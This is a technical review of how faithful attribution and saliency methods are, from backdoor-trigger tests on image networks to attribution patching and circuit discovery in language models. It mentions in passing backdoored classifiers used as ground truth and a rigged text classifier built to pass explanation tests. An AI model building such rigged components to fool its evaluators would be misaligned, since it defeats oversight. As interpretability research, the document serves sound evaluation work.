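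Their own test starts with an image that contains the trigger and replaces its highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean original. If the map is right, this removes the trigger and should restore the normal prediction. This is a clear improvement over black patches because every replacement pixel comes from a real version of the same image. However, the intermediate images can still contain fragments of a trigger, which the network may not have seen in training.

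### Does the size of the network matter?

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* also concludes from the trend tests that model size matters less than the complexity of the data. The four convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, had between 2.3 and 23.5 million parameters. All four learned the backdoor, with success rates above 99.5 percent, and Integrated Gradients, its noise-averaged variant and occlusion performed well on all of them.

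This is evidence against the idea that bigger networks have worse explanations. But neither parameter count nor depth determines how sharply a network's output bends. The four networks were about equally accurate on the same images, so they may have learned functions of similar shape. The comparison also includes no direct measure of saturation or of how quickly the gradients change.

The size of the trigger relative to the top 10 percent of the map also confounds the comparison between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger had 16 pixels and the top 10 percent had about 102, or six times as many. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, the trigger had 64 pixels and the top 10 percent had about 5,018, or 78 times as many. A Tiny ImageNet map could therefore include the whole trigger even if nearly all of its highest-scoring pixels were elsewhere. The researchers found it strange that the plain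 gradient did better on Tiny ImageNet, and suggested that richer data cause less saturation. The larger number of top-scoring pixels relative to the trigger is another possible reason.

Data and model complexity are also hard to separate, because a network has to learn a more complicated function to fit more complicated data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, after testing explanations on 32 datasets. They conclude that data complexity, through its effect on the model's decision boundaries, seems to matter more than the model's accuracy. Their strongest correlation, 0.71, is between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads its scores. This is partly a result of how the measure is defined, since its maximum is the logarithm of the number of features. They grouped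 results by accuracy rather than model type and included no neural networks, so their results can't establish whether the same conclusion holds for gradient maps.

In their depth experiment, Liu and colleagues found that extra layers led to more sign errors. This doesn't contradict the result on model size, because they added nonlinear steps to the same basic classifiers, while the other study compared finished designs that differ in width, depth and connections.

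### Rules of increasing complexity

A researcher can make the rule a network has to learn more complicated instead of enlarging the network. For *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A simple rule depends on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". A complex rule depends on several, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present". The researchers trained a network on each of seven such rules and checked its answers on new images with every combination of objects that the rule covers.

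A map counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that mattered. With the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. With the five complex rules, every method's average got worse, and with one exception, no method succeeded on all combinations of objects for any rule. In many cases, irrelevant objects received more of the score than relevant ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object in the image whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps.

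Scores also fell from simple to complex rules with a shallow network, with the deeper AlexNet and VGG16, and with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. They were lower still when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Maps also got worse when an image contained more objects, even though the rule stayed the same. These results are better evidence about complexity than a comparison of parameter counts, because the researchers changed what the network had to compute and kept its architecture the same.

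However, knowing the rule doesn't always determine the map. One of the complex rules is:

- if the small box is present, answer 1 if the large box is also present and 0 if it isn't;
- if the small box is absent, answer 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B.

For an image with an A and a small box, the answer is 0. Kim and colleagues count the small box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But without the small box the answer would still be 0, because of the A. We can also write the same rule starting with the letter, so that the letter does play a part. For an A, the answer is 1 only if both boxes are present. For a B, the answer is 0 only if the small box is present without the large one. With no letter, the answer is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 if only the small one is. Both versions give the same answer on every image that the original rule covers, so we can't tell which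 one the network computes by testing its answers.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared one linear classification task with three nonlinear ones. They tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with at least 80 percent accuracy on the tasks it was used for. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear task, each class has its own shape in a fixed position. In the first nonlinear task, the shape multiplies the background. In the second, the shape moves and rotates, and in the third, the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

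On smooth backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels are similar, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the tasks with moving shapes and with two signs. The effect of network complexity was mixed, and maps got worse as networks became more complex in only a few cases. With moving shapes, the convolutional network had better maps than the fully connected one, while in the nonlinear tasks with fixed shapes the fully connected network did relatively better. The fit between a network's design and its task therefore seems to matter as well as its complexity.

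There is also a problem with the definition of the right answer. Clark and colleagues call a pixel important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. This excludes suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label on their own but help the network to remove noise from other features. Suppose the first feature is the label plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. A good model is

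$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is correctly 1. Without the second feature, the output would be 4. Gradient times input gives $(4, -3)$, which describes the model exactly, but the benchmark would count the −3 as a false alarm. Clark and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that users often expect an explanation to identify features that really are related to the outcome, for example in medical diagnosis. That expectation is reasonable, but faithfulness concerns how the model uses its inputs. Part of the decline on smooth backgrounds, where suppressors are common, may come from maps that correctly show how the network uses the background.

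### Transparent models that grade the metrics

Most of these experiments use a known answer to judge attribution methods. Researchers can also use one to judge a metric, by giving it the correct explanation and checking how well that explanation scores. This test starts with a transparent model such as a decision tree, which *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) lists as a way to check attribution methods.

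Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four metrics this way. They trained decision trees, which make a series of yes-or-no checks on single pixels, to predict a number that depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. For each prediction, they used the pixels the tree had checked as the explanation, which they regard as perfectly faithful. They used one set of images with black backgrounds, where blacking out an area seldom created a strange pattern, and a second set with textured backgrounds.

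| Metric | Score they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation (random groups of features) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (one feature or region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation (a deletion test) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. But the explanations they treated as perfect are flawed, because they base each pixel's importance on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each question in the tree. Impurity describes the training data and needn't match a pixel's effect on the prediction. If the explanations were perfect, the result would be very damaging to the metrics, since a decision tree is about as simple as a model can be.

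For example, a decision tree with two questions might output 1 if two pixels are both white and 0 otherwise, checking pixel 1 first. If all four combinations of black and white are equally common, the first question reduces the variance of the labels by 0.0625 and the second by 0.125. The impurity-based explanation scores each pixel by this reduction, so it gives pixel 2 twice the importance of pixel 1. But the function treats the two pixels alike, and when both are white, blacking out either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. A metric would therefore be right to give this explanation less than a perfect score.

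The expected scores are also doubtful. Region Perturbation averages the drops in output as the test removes more of the image, so its best possible score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues showed the same for comprehensiveness. Infidelity treats the values in a map as slopes, but impurity scores are not slopes. The drop in the two correlations between black and textured backgrounds is more persuasive, and it fits the other evidence about unfamiliar inputs. But the two experiments used different trees, so part of the drop could be because impurity is a worse guide to the second tree.

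Shanklin and colleagues cite this study's conclusion as an example of what disagreement among metrics has led to. They argue that measuring how reliably a metric meets a requirement doesn't show that it specifies the requirement correctly. The same applies to tests with a known right answer, because calling an explanation perfect requires first deciding what faithfulness means.

A less demanding approach is to ask only whether a metric can tell a better explanation from a worse one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on a measure of this called diagnosticity. Given a collection $Z$ of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u_i$ and an unfaithful one $v_i$, the diagnosticity of a metric $M$ is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

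$$D(M) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\big[\, M(u_i) > M(v_i) \,\big]$$

The 2025 work edits models so that the faithful explanation is known, and extends the idea to explanations in ordinary language. Diagnosticity doesn't require a perfect score or a common scale, but the result depends on which unfaithful explanations are chosen. On the exponential function with two features, small-noise infidelity scores the true contributions, $(0.993, 0.1)$, better than a bad map such as $(-1, 1)$, but it scores the misleading gradient map better still. If all the unfaithful maps were like $(-1, 1)$, the metric would get a perfect diagnosticity score. The test can detect a bias towards gradients only if its pairs include gradient maps that are wrong.

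### Do metrics already fail on simple models?

Some faithfulness metrics do poorly when checked against a known right answer. The prediction gap failed Barr and colleagues' shuffling test on a logistic regression. In the colour-counting network, insertion matched the correct ranking only moderately, even when unfamiliar colours had no effect.

The tabular benchmark of Pereira and colleagues, which used logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensembles, shows another failure that doesn't require a complex network. Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on Faithfulness Estimate. Pereira and colleagues note that the method and the metric use similar perturbations, which can raise the correlation. In their least accurate group of models, on inputs that every model classified correctly, the average Faithfulness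 Estimate was 0.88 for Feature Ablation, 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and 0.08 for LIME. On Selectivity, a deletion test, the three were nearly tied at 0.635, 0.634 and 0.632. These figures show how much a close match between method and metric can affect scores, but without a known answer they can't show which metric is right.

So a simple model can expose a metric that depends on unfamiliar inputs or resembles the method it evaluates. A bias towards gradients is harder to expose on simple models. Gradient times input is correct on a linear model, so a high score there doesn't reveal a bias. Decision trees are unsuitable for testing gradient maps because their output is constant between thresholds and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The model has to be nonlinear and have useful gradients, but it can be as small as one counter step from Hao's network. At $u = 8$, reading an "a" moves the counter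 by 1, but gradient times input attributes only four millionths to that input. Infidelity with small enough noise would give this map an almost perfect score.

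## Do the same failures appear in large language models?

Every attention head in a transformer contains a softmax, which can saturate in the same way as Hao's counter. The softmax turns the scores for each word the head can attend to into weights, and it levels off as a weight approaches 0 or 1. Large language models have hundreds of these heads, so we might expect the gradient to be misleading there as well.

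Language models need different tests, though, because their features are tokens (words or pieces of words) or internal activations, the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the output. Researchers can't grey out a token as they would a pixel, so they mask it, replace an activation with its value from another prompt, or steer the model by adding to an activation. Replacement is especially useful because it lets researchers compare a gradient's estimate directly with the effect it is supposed to estimate.

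### Estimating a swap with a gradient

Suppose a model reads "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" and predicts "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Sally", the model loses its reason to prefer Mary to John. In activation patching, a researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the original with one activation set to its value from the altered prompt. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the output score, the effect is

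$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

An advantage of this test is that the model produces the replacement values itself for some prompt, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour. Using such values reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it, since $a'$ may never occur alongside the other activations.

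Each swap needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top \nabla M(a)$$

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient times input with the altered prompt as the baseline.

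It therefore fails when attention saturates. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the weight on one of them is $1/(1 + e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998. If the swap lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.878 to 0.119. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the score change of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.02, which is 44 times too small.

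Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind in Pythia-12B. Their fix recomputes the softmax after the swap and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This gives the exact change in attention weight, and doing it for all the affected activations takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure caused by cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A gradient that overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, at −9.9, gives a total of only 0.1. To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer's contribution switched off each time, and average the sizes of the estimates. Of the three worst-missed Pythia-12B neurons that this method corrected,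 two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as the explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect.

Despite these errors, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any other fast method tested, on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Its scores only set the order in which components were swapped, so a false alarm wastes one run, whereas a missed component may never get tested.

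The gradient can also overestimate an effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient-based estimates with the effects of actually swapping activations. The fit was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the size of the actual effects.

### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in five model families. They start from the next term in the approximation:

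$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. They compute the second term with one extra backward pass, or divide the swap into several steps and correct each one. In the attention example, a single correction raises the predicted drop from 0.02 to 0.10. Five steps give 0.92, close to the true 0.878.

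The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The name task is the Mary and John problem, and in the fact task the model has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
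| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The error depends much more on the task than on model size, as in the backdoor experiments on image networks. But the kind of perturbation may explain part of the difference between tasks, because the name task used a natural change of name while the fact task replaced a token with a random one.

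Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the swapped component. This explanation is convincing for the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, where five steps removed over 80 percent of the error, but less so for facts. When one activation moves along a straight line, completeness guarantees that Integrated Gradients will equal the effect of the swap, given enough steps. Yet on Gemma-2-2B the two multi-step methods agree to within a tenth of a point while both are about 40 percent off. On Pythia's name task, the error of Integrated Gradients was 17.3 percent with ten steps and about 18.5 percent with 35. Something besides curvature probably contributes to the gap between these estimates and the measured swaps, such as a difference in what each changes.

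*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still calls the adequacy of attribution patching an open problem. In its experiments, freezing the attention weights preserved 90 percent of the effect of swapping whole internal states, so saturated attention can't be the main source of error everywhere.

### Components that cover for each other

Real swaps can miss a component too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we suppress the score of either of the first two positions, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. If we suppress both, the output falls to 0. This is the same structure as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

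They call this attention self-repair and show what it does to the gradient. Let $s_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ the rate at which the output $z$ changes with that weight. The gradient for the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \, (g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences are zero and the gradient vanishes, even at a weight of 0.5, far from saturation. Recomputing the softmax doesn't help, because actually swapping one score has no effect either. A metric that compares the gradient with single swaps would give the gradient a perfect score.

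The GIM method flattens the softmax during the backward pass. This gives more weight to positions with different values, so the differences no longer cancel. GIM also corrects double counting by halving the gradient where the query and key are multiplied. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the input once through each factor.

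Edin and colleagues report that their method, GIM, has the best results so far on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark. But Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effects of single swaps on 12 of 13 tasks. These findings are compatible because GIM is built to estimate the effect of changing several components together, and its estimates should differ from the effects of single swaps wherever components can replace each other.

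### From scores to circuits

A circuit is a small set of connections that is supposed to explain how a model does a task. To test one, researchers keep the circuit's activations and replace everything outside it with values from the altered prompt. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is faithful. This test resembles the sufficiency test for words, and it changes thousands of connections at once.

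Earlier researchers often judged automatically found circuits by their overlap with circuits worked out by hand. Circuits from attribution patching did well on that measure, but Hanna and colleagues showed that they could still be unfaithful. In one of their six tasks, GPT-2 small had to continue phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The attribution patching circuits failed completely on this task until they contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The other methods avoided this failure because they gave a high score to one essential connection, from the input to the first feed-forward block. Leaving out a single connection barely changes the overlap, however important that connection is.

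Their repair borrows from Integrated Gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big( z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z') \Big)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words), and $L$ is the loss. Five blends were enough. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the two prompts must line up token by token.

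The repaired circuits were at least as faithful as the plain gradient's on all six tasks. On the name task, though, both kinds levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance, while circuits based on real swaps soon passed 0.8. The repair also didn't consistently reduce the error of individual estimates. Over all connections, its ranking matched the ranking from real swaps less closely than the plain gradient's did. It matched more closely only among roughly the top 50, which matter most for a small circuit.

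Mueller and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models and more tasks. Their main score measures how far circuits of different sizes are from reproducing the model's behaviour, so lower is better. They also trained a small model to use a known circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. On that test, higher scores are better and 0.5 is chance level.

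| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real swaps | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The integrated-gradient version did best on average, though not in every column. Surprisingly, the gradient estimates often beat the real swaps that they approximate, and real swaps did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran the swaps on fewer examples, since swaps take more compute, and because single swaps don't reliably predict what happens when many connections change together. Agreement with single swaps is not enough to show that a method finds the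 right circuit.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions to such features using GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and sentences from film reviews.

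They trained two read-outs, one linear and one a small network with 32 ReLUs, to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive. They then scored the features for each read-out with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. To check the scores, they steered GPT-2 by raising one feature slightly at the last token, then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

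The table shows rank correlations across 116 features. Importance compares the sizes of scores and effects, and direction also accounts for their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Read-out | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weights of the read-out | 0.096 | 0.410* |
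| ReLU | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| ReLU | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| ReLU | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods give identical scores on the linear read-out, as they must on any linear model with the same baseline. Their scores differ on the ReLU read-out but are hardly better. Gradient times input did somewhat worse on importance, although a difference of 0.08 across 116 features is weak evidence. Even the significant results are fragile, because none remained significant after correction when the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features.

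Xie and Al-Moubayed chose steering to test whether a feature matters to GPT-2 itself. Steering bypasses the read-outs, so these correlations don't measure how faithful the attributions are to the read-outs. For the linear read-out, the attributions are exactly right. A low correlation may therefore mean that GPT-2 and the read-out use the features differently.

The near-zero result for direction probably has a simpler cause. The researchers averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear read-out, with weight $w_j$, the average is

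$$w_j \, \big( \text{mean over the 2,000 sentences} - \text{mean over 100 background sentences} \big)$$

where the means are of the feature's activation. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to a coin toss. The weights don't have this problem. They are also slopes, the appropriate quantity for predicting what happens when a feature rises, and they predicted direction fairly well.

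The study does support its warning that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness. On the linear read-out, the methods agree perfectly, but their averaged scores give no information about direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create cases with a known cause. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, the attributions were reasonably good at identifying the features that had changed, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.520, close to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

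### Masks that keep too much

Most users care about the words of the prompt. In January 2026, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined two popular scores for word attributions in models that write one token at a time. Both scores treat the attribution of a word, $s_i$, as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with probability $s_i$, and soft comprehensiveness removes it with that probability. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities on the full text and on the masked text, and $D_0$ the distance when every word is gone. Then

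$$\text{Soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0, \, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher scores are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. If a map gives every word a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes all of it, so the map gets 1 on both. This map is the text equivalent of Fake-CAM, the image map that highlights almost everything. A careful method that gives most words low scores is at a disadvantage on both tests.

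To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the maps (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.81, 0.25, 0.01) rank three words identically, but their averages are 0.5 and 0.36. Each value in the second map is the square of the corresponding value in the first, so the two maps become identical after the correction and get the same score. Huang and Chan repeat the test for different values of $\pi$ and take the area under the curve.

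On Llama and Mistral models, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness score, but no method dominated on corrected sufficiency. The correction makes the amount of masking equal, but the masks still set word embeddings to zero, producing inputs these models didn't encounter in training.

The researchers also run each test both with attention recomputed after masking and with the attention weights frozen. When the model recomputes its attention, it can shift attention to the remaining words, as in self-repair. With the weights frozen, the test mainly measures the loss of the masked words' content.

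### Training the model for the test

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed in August 2026 to train a model on the same kinds of perturbation that researchers will later use to test its explanations. They define an attribution as faithful if it satisfies two conditions. Agreement means that it predicts the effect of an intervention on the output, $\Delta \ell$, to within a tolerance $\xi$:

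$$\big| \Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell \big| \le \xi$$

A test is valid if the model's training covered the perturbed inputs that the test uses. Steerling-8B learns by filling in randomly masked tokens, so its training covers inputs in which a mask marks a missing word. A word's score is how much the output falls when a mask replaces it.

Training the model on masked texts gives researchers a sounder way to detect a misleading gradient map than using zeros or grey patches, because the model's output on a masked text then reflects something it has learned. But this training doesn't settle which words to mask, and masking one at a time still misses words that can replace each other. The gradient also remains unreliable, because the training doesn't make the model's function linear between a word and a mask.

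Steerling-8B also has a layer of labelled concepts whose contributions, together with a remainder, add up exactly to the output. Agreement is perfect for that step because it is linear, but the network that computes the concepts from the words is nonlinear.

The training also changes the model being explained. Practice at filling gaps should make a model better at inferring a missing word from its neighbours, so masking that word may have less effect than it would in an ordinary model. This isn't a problem for someone who uses Steerling-8B, because the explanation describes the model they use. Any loss in performance is moderate, since on average it scores within about 10 percent of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But we can't use Steerling-8B's masking scores to find out which words another model relied on.

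Validity is also a weaker condition than it sounds. The rigged text classifier of Hsia and colleagues would literally satisfy it, because its detector had also trained on texts with missing words. There is a stronger case for validity in Steerling-8B, because its training rewards correct predictions on masked text. Masking several words together and comparing the result with what the single-word scores predict would be a useful further check.
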